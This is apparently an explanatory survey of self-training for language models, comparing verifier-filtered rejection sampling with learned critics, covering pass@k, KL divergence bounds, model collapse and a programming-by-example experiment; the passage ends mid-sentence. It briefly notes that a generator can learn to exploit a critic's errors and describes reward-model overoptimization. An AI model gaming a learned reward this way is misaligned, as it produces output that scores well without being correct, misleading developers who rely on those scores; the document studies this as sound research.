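# Choosing self-generated training data: learned critics versus verifier-filtered rejection sampling

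## The self-training loop, the verifier and the critic

Self-training means training a language model further on its own output to improve it. Developers use it when good examples, such as worked mathematics solutions and tested programs, are scarce, because a model can produce many attempts much faster than people can write them. Many of the attempts are wrong, so the outcome depends on how the developer picks which to train on. The simplest policy keeps every attempt that passes an automatic check. A more elaborate policy also uses a second trained model to rank the attempts, and keeps only the best.

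In the self-training loop, a developer collects prompts, such as a few thousand mathematics problems. The model under training, called the generator, writes k outputs for each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that the outputs differ. A selection rule discards some of them. The developer fine-tunes the generator on the rest, adjusting its parameters so that each kept output becomes more probable given its prompt, and then samples again from the improved model. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one, and a trained model can later take over the picking.

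In the fine-tuning step, the developer minimises the negative log-likelihood of the kept text, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the output. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes each round of the loop as maximising $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$, with $r=1$ for an output that passes the check and $r=0$ for one that fails. Discarded outputs have weight zero, so the selection rule affects training only through the outputs it keeps, and training does not push the model away from the discarded ones.

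### Verifiers, survivors and the selection ceiling

A verifier is an automatic check that passes or fails an output, and an output that passes is called a survivor. For a math problem, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values.

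A sample that passes the verifier can still be wrong. A solution may reach the right number through two errors that cancel, and a program may fail on an input the tests don't cover. A false positive is a sample that passes but is wrong by the standard that matters for its intended use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of teaching, where students need correct steps and a right answer with wrong steps may do harm.

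Precision is the share of kept outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the filter keeps. Measuring either requires a better standard than the verifier, such as human graders or a much larger test suite.

Pass@k describes the candidates before any filtering: it is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. An estimate from exactly k samples per problem is noisy, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

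$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The ratio is the probability that k outputs drawn from the n are all wrong. Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. This makes pass@k the selection ceiling, the accuracy of a perfect selector, which fails only when none of the candidates is correct. If "correct" only means "passed the tests", the measured ceiling includes false positives and is too high.

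### Kinds of critic

A critic is a trained model that scores or ranks candidates. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a critic predicts whether something is correct, and a generator can learn to exploit its errors during training, whereas a verifier runs a fixed programmatic test. The literature uses both terms loosely, and several works below call their critics "verifiers".

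An outcome reward model scores a whole output. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which also introduced GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems they used. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a separate model to predict the label. The standard loss is $-[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)]$, where $y$ is the label (1 for correct) and $r$ is the predicted probability that the solution is correct.

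These labels require only an answer key, but they mark a solution "correct" even when flawed reasoning reached the right answer by luck. The training data therefore contain no label that separates good solutions from bad ones among those that pass the verifier. A critic trained on these labels can rank those solutions usefully only by generalising from other solutions in which the same bad reasoning led to a wrong answer. This can happen, as on GSM8K, where Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome models agreed more closely with step-by-step correctness labels than with the final-answer labels used to train them.

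When there is no answer key, human preferences can supply the labels. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained their reward model on pairs of chatbot replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The model matched the recorded preference on about 75% of held-out pairs.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and step labels are harder to get. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After cleaning the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. PRM800K, the most widely used data set of this kind, took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (2025).

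*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically instead of using annotators. A second model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The "hard" estimate labels the step 1 if any of the eight answers is right, and the "soft" estimate is the fraction that are right. Both measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer, which is a looser standard than correctness. A wrong step can get a hard label of 1 if the second model corrects the mistake, or reaches the right answer by luck, in just one completion. To rank whole solutions, *Math-Shepherd* gives each one the score of its lowest-scoring step.

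Other models can label steps too. *ScalePRM* has a model check each step many times and aggregates the judgements, without using annotators or known answers. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, used the language model QwQ-32B to label steps. The research team also annotated 50 of the same trajectories by hand, and their step labels matched the model's 84% of the time. Some of the noise in such labels ends up in the critic. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased because they learn from imperfect supervision.

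A generative judge produces its verdict as text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave a model a problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and fine-tuned it to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. The score is the probability of "Yes". In a longer version, the model first writes out a check of the solution, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

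Zhang and colleagues needed example checks to train the longer version, and they had a model write those too. Keeping every check with the right verdict left many poor ones in, because a blind guess between yes and no is right half the time. This was the keep-all rule with a weak verifier, which let false positives through. To fix the problem, they gave the model a reference solution while it wrote the checks. Many developers skip the training and prompt an off-the-shelf model to judge, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

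### The selection rules on one prompt

In this example, the prompt is "write a function that returns the largest number in a list", and every list in the unit tests contains a positive number. A common mistake is to start the running maximum at zero, which returns 0 instead of −2 for the list −5, −2. The generator writes eight candidates, and five pass the tests, but two of those five contain this mistake. The critic scores in this example are invented.

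| Candidate | Unit tests | Truly correct | Critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | yes | 0.84 |
| B | pass | yes | 0.77 |
| C | pass | no (starts at zero) | 0.71 |
| D | pass | yes | 0.52 |
| E | pass | no (starts at zero) | 0.33 |
| F | fail | no (sorts the wrong way) | 0.90 |
| G | fail | no | 0.41 |
| H | fail | no | 0.08 |

Each selection rule turns the same eight candidates into a different training set.

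| Rule | Rows kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-all: every survivor | A, B, C, D, E | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| One-per-prompt: a random survivor | one of A to E | 3/5 on average | 1/5 on average |
| Critic-pick: the top-scored survivor | A | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Critic alone, no verifier | F | 0/1 | 0/3 |

The keep-all rule trains the generator on all three correct programs and on the slip twice. The critic-pick rule keeps only one program, which is correct here, and discards the other two correct ones. It is also riskier on this one prompt, because if C had scored 0.86, the only training row would have been wrong. Without the verifier, nothing corrects the critic when it scores a neat program highly even though the program sorts in the wrong direction.

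Keep-all and critic-pick differ in both how many rows they keep and how they choose them. The one-per-prompt rule separates these two effects because it keeps as many rows as critic-pick but doesn't rank them. The prompt in the example is divergent, meaning that its survivors include both outputs that are actually correct and outputs that are not. When a prompt's survivors are all correct or all incorrect, ranking them cannot change the precision.

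In the same example, n = 8 and c = 3, so pass@1 is 3/8, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64, and pass@8 is 1. A researcher who trusted the unit tests would set c = 5 and report a pass@1 of 5/8.

A critic can also be used to rank outputs across prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares keeping the top output for each prompt with keeping the top five overall, using an example of five prompts with four outputs each. The overall rule keeps two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score is only 0.6. Ranking this way therefore selects problems as well as solutions, and it may drop the hard problems.

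### Origins

Alternating search with imitation goes back at least to expert iteration, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method in which a fast "apprentice" learns to copy a slower "expert". In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues applied a trained critic to word problems, but only to choose which of 100 solutions to return for a test problem. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used a verifier to filter training data. Their generator wrote one solution per problem, always taking the most probable next token, and they kept the solution if its answer was right, so the keep-all and one-per-prompt rules were equivalent. For failed problems they supplied the answer as a hint, kept the explanation if it reached that answer, and deleted the hint. They restarted from the original model in each round to avoid overfitting. Later in 2022 Uesato and colleagues kept every correct solution in some runs, one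 random correct solution in others, and in others the solution that the outcome model scored highest out of 96, without checking its answer.

In April 2023, RAFT selected training data by the critic's score alone. It samples K replies to each prompt, fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward, and repeats. That August, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, removed those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, and kept one remaining solution for each distinct list of equations. This is the keep-all rule after removal of near-duplicates, with no critic and a single round. In the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on machine translation, which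 has no answer key. They kept every output that a learned reward model scored above a threshold, and raised the threshold in successive rounds of fine-tuning on the same samples. Singh and colleagues then adapted ReST to mathematics and code by replacing the learned score with a pass-or-fail check, so raising the threshold has no effect. They kept at most ten solutions per problem because easy problems yield more correct solutions and would otherwise be overrepresented in the training set.

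"Rejection sampling" now covers both approaches. In statistics, where the term comes from, it means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and discarding those that fail a criterion. For language models, Lambert describes filtering samples with a reward model, while Yuan and colleagues use the term for filtering them with an answer check. A claim that rejection sampling works is therefore hard to interpret until one knows which filter was used.

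### Choosing an answer and choosing training rows

The procedure Cobbe and colleagues ran on test problems, known as best-of-N, samples N candidates, scores them and returns the top one. It doesn't change the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also tested their critics this way. A good best-of-N result is a weak reason to let the same critic choose training data, mainly because what the critic has to work with differs between the two uses.

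When a model answers a new question, there is no answer key, so the critic must separate right final answers from wrong ones. Much of its benefit can come from avoiding outputs that an answer key would have rejected. In training on problems with known answers, the verifier has already removed those outputs, and the critic only ranks the rest. Suppose a critic always scored candidates A to E, which pass the unit tests, above F, G and H, which fail, but ordered A to E at random. It would always select a passing candidate in best-of-N sampling, but it would choose training examples no better than a random draw from the candidates that passed.

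Discarding correct programs also does more harm in training. A user who receives program A loses nothing if B and D are discarded, but a training set without them has fewer correct examples and perhaps fewer ways of solving the problem. The generator also changes from round to round, so its later outputs may differ from the early ones a critic was trained on. Uesato and colleagues retrained their reward model after every round in some runs and left it fixed in others.

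A direct test of a critic is to train one copy of the generator on the critic's picks and another on the same number of randomly chosen outputs, then compare the two models. Lambert provides code for this comparison on GSM8K. The code draws its random controls from all the sampled outputs, so measuring what a critic adds to a verifier would require drawing both training sets only from outputs that pass the verifier.

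## What theory says a selector can add

Once a verifier has removed the outputs that fail, a critic can make the training set more accurate only by choosing better among those that pass. Counting prompts is enough to calculate the maximum gain. Predicting what the generator learns from the chosen examples, and what happens when the verifier or the critic makes mistakes, requires more theory.

### The gain from ranking survivors

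If a developer keeps one survivor per prompt, a critic's pick can differ in correctness from a random one only on divergent prompts, because on every other prompt the survivors are all correct or all wrong, or there are none.

Let $d$ be the share of all prompts that are divergent, $a$ the critic's hit rate on them (how often its pick is correct) and $b$ the hit rate of a random pick. If $s$ is the share of prompts whose survivors are all correct, the critic keeps a correct output on a share $s + da$ of prompts, and random choice does so on $s + db$. The critic's gain is

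$$(s + da) - (s + db) = d(a-b).$$

If 20% of prompts are divergent, and the critic is right on 90% of them and a random pick on 50%, the gain is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If only 2% were divergent, the same critic would add 0.8 points. A perfect critic would gain 10 points in the 20% case. A critic that did worse than chance on divergent prompts would make the training set less accurate. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports counts that fit the identity. On 200 programming tasks, the critic gained 18, all among the 45 divergent tasks.

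The identity describes the training examples, not the accuracy of the model trained on them. It also assumes one output per prompt. On any single prompt, the keep-all rule is as precise as a random pick is on average, but it gives more weight to prompts with many survivors, which may itself matter. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model trained on the first accepted solution to each question outperformed one trained on all accepted solutions.

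Only the critic's ranking within a prompt affects $a$. Evaluations of critics often pool outputs from different problems and report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A critic can do well on this measure just by recognising easy problems. For example, suppose an easy problem has nine correct outputs and one wrong, and a hard problem has one correct and nine wrong. A critic that scores every output 0.8 on the easy problem and 0.3 on the hard one has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot rank outputs for the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the pooled AUROC into within-problem and between-problem parts, and shows that any score that depends only on the question has a within-problem AUROC of one half.

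*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also argues that a judge's overall agreement with the truth poorly predicts how well it picks among candidates for one prompt. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests selectors only on prompts with both correct and incorrect samples. On such prompts from the number puzzle Countdown, its critic had a selection error of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority vote. No verifier had filtered these samples, so the task was easier than ranking samples that had all passed one.

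### When a critic has something to add

The gain is positive only if the candidates that pass the verifier include both correct and wrong ones, and the critic has information that the verifier did not apply. In the earlier largest-number example, the unit tests missed the mistake of starting the running maximum at zero, but a critic could give that program a lower score if it had learned from other programs that this mistake often causes errors.

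Strozzi's experiment had the same structure. The verifier was an exact interpreter, but at selection time it could check each program against only two examples. The critic had learned to predict whether a program would also work on hidden ones. When the verifier could use five examples, or when the generator improved, fewer prompts were divergent and the critic added less. A critic that is worth using in the first round of self-training may therefore not be worth using in the third.

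If the verifier applies the full standard of correctness, every surviving solution is correct and $d$ is zero. A critic can then rank solutions only by other properties, such as the quality of their reasoning, their length, or how much they differ from those already in the training set. These properties can matter a lot. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) found that models trained on varied but incorrect responses outperformed models trained on correct responses sampled independently.

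### What the generator learns from each rule

Fine-tuning on survivors moves the generator towards its own output distribution, restricted to outputs that pass. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the generator's probability of writing output $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $z$ be the pass rate on that prompt. The target is

$$q(y \mid x, \text{pass}) = \begin{cases} q(y \mid x)/z & \text{if } y \text{ passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

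The average negative log-likelihood of the outputs that pass the verifier is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one they came from. Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing output by $1/z$, where $z$ is the probability that an output passes, so their relative probabilities stay the same and an output with probability zero stays at zero. A critic's picks change the relative probabilities, but a critic can't pick an output that the generator never writes.

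A model rarely gives correct outputs a probability of exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token, and hence every finite output, a positive probability. In practice, the limit is whether the sample contains a correct output. If each attempt is correct with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct output in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$, this is about 7.7% with 8 attempts and 47% with 64. For $p$ of one in a million, 64 attempts would produce a correct output on about one prompt in 16,000, and neither rule would have a correct output to select for the rest.

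The rules also differ in how far they move the target from the generator. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(target probability / generator probability) over outputs drawn from the target. A small value suggests that fine-tuning will leave most of the model's other abilities intact. Filtering makes every output that passes $1/z$ times as likely, so the divergence is $\log(1/z)$.

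Many papers used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence from the original model when keeping the top-scored of $n$ samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when every output is very improbable, but can be far too high otherwise. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence stays below $\log 2$ while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Filtering with a verifier that passes half the samples gives exactly $\log 2$, and the true divergence approaches this value because picking the best of many samples by a pass-or-fail score amounts to filtering.

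When a critic picks from $m$ survivors, the two divergences add, because each output's probability is multiplied first by $1/z$ and then by the critic's factor. The table applies these formulas to a few cases, using natural logarithms.

| Selection on one prompt | KL divergence from the generator |
|---|---|
| Filter, pass rate 5/8 | 0.47 |
| Filter, pass rate 1/100 | 4.61 |
| Critic's pick of 8 samples, no verifier | at most 1.20 |
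| Critic's pick of 64 samples, no verifier | at most 3.17 |
| Filter at pass rate 5/8, then critic's pick of 5 survivors | at most 1.28 |

On hard prompts, where few outputs pass, the verifier accounts for most of the movement. Using the critic to choose among those few outputs adds less than one unit.

If the generator exactly matched the filtered distribution for a prompt, a second round with the same verifier would change nothing, because all its outputs on that prompt would already pass. With a critic, each round moves the generator further towards whatever that critic scores highest. If the first round trains the generator to produce the best of eight outputs, then picking the best of eight again in the second round is equivalent to picking the best of 64 original outputs.

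All these limits apply to one prompt at a time. A generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning a method on problems it can already solve may raise its success rate on problems where correct outputs were too rare to sample. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves a version of this for a family of simple reasoning tasks. In its experiments, a model labelled longer problems, trained on its own labels, and then repeated the process at double the length. It could solve longer problems after each stage. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) derives a finite-sample guarantee that strengthens with more prompts and more answers per prompt. These results give developers a reason to collect more prompts as well as to sample more from each one.

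### When the generator is its own critic

A critic trained on human labels brings in outside information. If the model judges its own outputs instead, no outside information enters, and the data-processing inequality from information theory implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why such training can still help. A model can easily compute how probable an output is, but finding its most probable output may require an infeasible search. Self-training can do some of that search once and store the result in the parameters. They call this sharpening, and describe the benefit as computational rather than statistical.

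In their main analysis, the critic's score is simply $\log q(y \mid x)$, the generator's own log-probability for the whole output. The algorithm draws $N$ outputs for each of $n$ prompts, keeps the most probable one for each prompt and fine-tunes on those. The goal is a model that gives probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the original generator's most probable output $y^*(x)$, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient,

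$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{q(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

which is 100 if the most probable output has probability 0.01 on every prompt. Up to constants, the share of prompts on which the algorithm fails is at most

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta n} + \frac{C}{N^*}, \qquad N = N^*\log(2/\delta),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce and $\rho$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. More prompts shrink the first term, and more samples per prompt shrink the second. With $C = 100$ and a target of 10% failures, the second term calls for something like a thousand samples per prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples outputs and evaluates their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual outputs can avoid this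 dependence if the set of possible models has enough structure.

The guarantee assumes that some model in the set can represent the distribution of the selected outputs. A more serious limitation is that the theorem is about the most probable output, which may be wrong. Whether more probable outputs are more likely to be correct depends on the model and the task. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that returning the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

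In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found a case where a model's own probabilities did not help select better answers. They trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices and had it produce 50 candidates for each matrix. A perfect selector would have found an answer within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of matrices. Choosing the candidate that the model rated most probable succeeded for 19.2%, slightly less than the 20.2% from greedy decoding.

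Research in 2026 has extended the theory to repeated rounds and related algorithms. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that for linear softmax models, a simplified class, the effect of poor initial coverage shrinks exponentially over rounds. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also treats self-improvement as a computational gain, and studies the distribution obtained by raising a model's probabilities to a power and rescaling them. Errors in the self-assessment still limit self-improvement. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proof that the verifier's accuracy caps the improvement, and a study in which rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped at first but ended in a sudden collapse.

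### Training through an imperfect filter

Feng and colleagues also asked how accurate a filter must be for training on generated data to work at all. In their model, every example has one of two labels, and the generator gives the wrong label with probability $e$. A filter keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ (its recall) and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. A linear classifier then trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier reaches perfect accuracy if $e$ is below the breakdown point

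$$e_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and zero accuracy if $e$ is above it. The condition $e < e_\star$ is the same as $(1-e)\phi > e\psi$, so it requires more than half of the kept examples to be correct. Without a filter, the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time. A filter that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%.

Only the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$ matters in this theorem, so a filter could discard most of the correct examples without affecting the result. This holds only when data are unlimited. The all-or-nothing outcome also depends on having two labels, because all the wrong answers are then identical and can be more common than the right one. Wrong programs can fail in many different ways, so the exact threshold probably doesn't apply to code. The theorem also assumes that the filter's decisions on each example are independent and that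 its error rate is the same for both labels.

The broader prediction did hold in their eigenvalue experiments. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered outputs was worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 true examples. Accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect filter, and with imperfect filters it rose with the breakdown point.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on its own news summaries. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the one that wrote them. Selecting with the newer Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, did about as well as random selection. The researchers suggest that the summaries Llama-2 selected were easier for it to learn from, and point out that the larger pool of articles added new information even though the summaries did not. How well a model does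 a task is evidently a weak predictor of how well it selects another model's attempts at that task.

False positives also make up a larger share of the survivors on harder prompts. Suppose a verifier passes every correct output and 2% of wrong ones. About 2% of survivors are wrong if the generator is right half the time, but about two thirds are wrong if it is right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect, and human experts who rechecked passing solutions found more false positives on prompts that had needed more attempts. A critic therefore has the most room to beat a random pick on hard prompts with a correct survivor. Verifiers also vary greatly in strictness. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), 887 of 888 candidate programs passed a check that they build, but only 73 of those also passed a strict test of whether they launch properly.

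*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that, over several rounds, a filter removes only the errors it can detect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the long-run result for linear regression, where the aim is to estimate a true parameter vector $\theta^\star$. The filter accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the predictions of another vector, $\theta_c$, which represents the information built into the filter. The filter's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$.

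In a single round, filtering makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it towards $\theta_c$. The estimate improves if the bias is small and there are enough accepted points. Over many rounds, the pull dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat\theta_k$ after round $k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le r^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad 0<r<1,$$

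and that the noise vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model ends up at $\theta_c$, whether or not that is the truth. A stricter filter gets it there faster. With a slightly biased filter, performance can improve for several rounds and then level off or decline.

The estimate drifts steadily because a linear model with fixed noise can't reproduce the filtered distribution. After each round it generates unacceptable points again, and removing them pulls the estimate further. The earlier point that a second pass through the same verifier changes nothing applies when the model can reproduce that distribution. A language model can represent a filtered distribution much better than a linear model can, so the drift may be weaker with one.

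Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a single true parameter, which may not exist for language. But they also saw early gains followed by a plateau in an image generator that learned to draw digits and a small language model that wrote news summaries. With weak filters, the image generator plateaued earlier or got worse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) also found that performance rose and then fell over repeated rounds when the amount of selected data per round stayed constant, and that increasing the amount made a decline less likely.

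### Selecting too hard with a flawed critic

Even a critic that ranks most outputs correctly can do harm if it has to choose from too many. Suppose 50% of a generator's outputs are correct, and 1% are errors that the critic scores above everything else. The critic ranks all other outputs perfectly. When it chooses from $n$ outputs, its pick is correct if they include a correct output and none of these high-scoring errors, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.49^n$. That is 50% for one output, 92% for eight and 53% for 64. By the earlier argument, two ideal rounds of training on the best of eight, with the same critic, would also end at 53%. A verifier prevents this only if it rejects the high-scoring errors.

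*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) demonstrated the effect by using one reward model as the true standard and training others to imitate it. Selecting harder by an imitation's score raised the true score at first and eventually lowered it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put bounds on the damage. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the critic's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the critic's pick from $N$ samples with the output of a better model, whose overlap with the generator is given by a coverage coefficient $C$ (smaller is better). Provided $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall in true quality is, up to constants, at most

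$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as more samples make a good output more likely. The second grows because picking the top-scoring of $N$ samples can make any output up to $N$ times as probable, including rare ones that the critic badly overrates. The mean squared error on the picks can therefore be $N$ times as large as on ordinary outputs. Even with the best $N$, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that picking the top score can't do better in general.

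InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to choosing the top-scoring output, accepts an output with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, which limits how much more likely a rare output can become. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples. On GSM8K, accuracy under the top-score rule rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

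The case against the top-score rule depends on how one measures error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that doubling all the critic's scores changes the squared error but not the picks. They instead measure the critic's error by how often it orders two typical outputs wrongly, and judge the result by how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one. By these standards, picking the top score is optimal if $N$ is well chosen. It was already known to be optimal when quality is either right or wrong, as in mathematics with an answer key. Too large an $N$ still does harm, so they also propose a variant that avoids this harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a different approach, also based on pessimism, and argues that real reward models may not err in the worst way the earlier theory allows.

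In all of this work, a more accurate critic can safely choose from more candidates, but improving accuracy takes much more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained critics on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the largest true improvement achievable by selecting with each critic. The improvement followed $\alpha + \beta\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

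## A controlled test with an exact checker and a learned critic

In Strozzi's experiment, a generator sees two examples of an edit and writes programs in a small text-editing language to reproduce it. The interpreter rejects programs that fail on either example, and a critic ranks the survivors. Hidden examples show which survivors are correct, so the experiment can measure how well the critic ranks them above the wrong ones. Taking the critic's top-ranked program solved 9.1 percentage points more tasks than taking a survivor without ranking.

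The critic chose answers only at evaluation, never training examples, so this result doesn't show which rule produces better training data. When Strozzi trained generators on their own programs, every training program had also passed the hidden examples, so a critic would have had almost no errors left to remove. The baseline in the critic experiment takes one program per task that passed the two-example check, and no run trained a generator on all such programs. All the evidence comes from one small model in one artificial domain, with two rounds of retraining, and the critic and generator share the same underlying model.

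### Why the interpreter can't choose among survivors

The tasks are a form of programming by example. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) define the problem as finding a program that reproduces a few given input-output pairs. The program succeeds if it also gives the right outputs on hidden inputs. The best-known product of this kind is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a spreadsheet edit from examples.

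A few examples rarely determine a single program. In a sample prompt that Strozzi prints, "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R". Returning the first letter after the space fits both examples, and so does returning the last capital letter. For "Ian McDonald", the first rule gives "M" and the second gives "D". An interpreter can check exactly whether a program fits the given examples, but both programs do, so it can't determine which output the user wanted for this name.

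Designers of these systems faced the problem long before language models. According to *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019), a few examples may leave many programs that fit them but behave differently, so a typical system uses a carefully tuned ranking function to choose the one most likely to do what the user expects on new data. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) trained such a function with supervised machine learning so that users could supply fewer examples. A critic does the same job when it ranks the language model outputs that pass the checker.

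The benefit of ranking depends on how often a program that fits the examples is wrong. Li and Ellis fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter code model for text editing, sampled many programs for each problem and returned a random one that fitted the examples. The returned program was right on 82% of problems, and at least one sampled program was right on 88%, so a perfect critic could have added at most 6 points. In Strozzi's setting, the corresponding figures were 34.1% and 46.7%, so a perfect critic could have added at most 12.6 points.

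### The tasks, the generator and the critic

Programs in the language join a few pieces, called atoms, such as a fixed string or part of the input. To create a task, Strozzi samples a random program and runs it on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes. Strozzi discards programs whose outputs are empty or just copy the input, and about 70% of attempts give a usable task. It is therefore easy to produce tasks with known solutions, even though recovering the program from its examples is hard for the model.

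The interpreter compares outputs character by character and raises an error if a program reads a position outside the input. If it substituted the nearest valid position instead, two programs that agree on the visible examples but differ on other inputs could look identical, which would hide the differences under study.

Strozzi tested how much the two visible examples narrow the choice of program by trying five random alternative programs on each of 200 tasks. Only five of the 1,000 programs fitted the examples. This makes the check look stricter than it is in practice, because a trained generator tailors its programs to the examples. On more than a third of the evaluation tasks, at least one of the generator's wrong programs fitted both examples.

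The evaluation uses two fixed banks of 200 tasks. Programs in the easy bank have up to three atoms, and those in the hard bank have up to four. Each task has twelve examples. In the standard setting, two are visible and ten are hidden, and the generator writes eight candidates.

The generator and the critic are both adapters for Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about 4 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. Here it is about 0.8% of the total. Everything ran on one consumer graphics card, which loaded the two adapters one after the other. Strozzi first fine-tuned the generator on synthetic tasks with programs of up to three atoms.

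The critic's training data came from the generator's own candidates. The interpreter labelled each one according to whether it worked beyond the visible examples. The critic's prompt contains the visible examples and one candidate program, and asks whether the program captures the transformation for unseen inputs of the same kind. Its score is the margin

$$m = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}},$$

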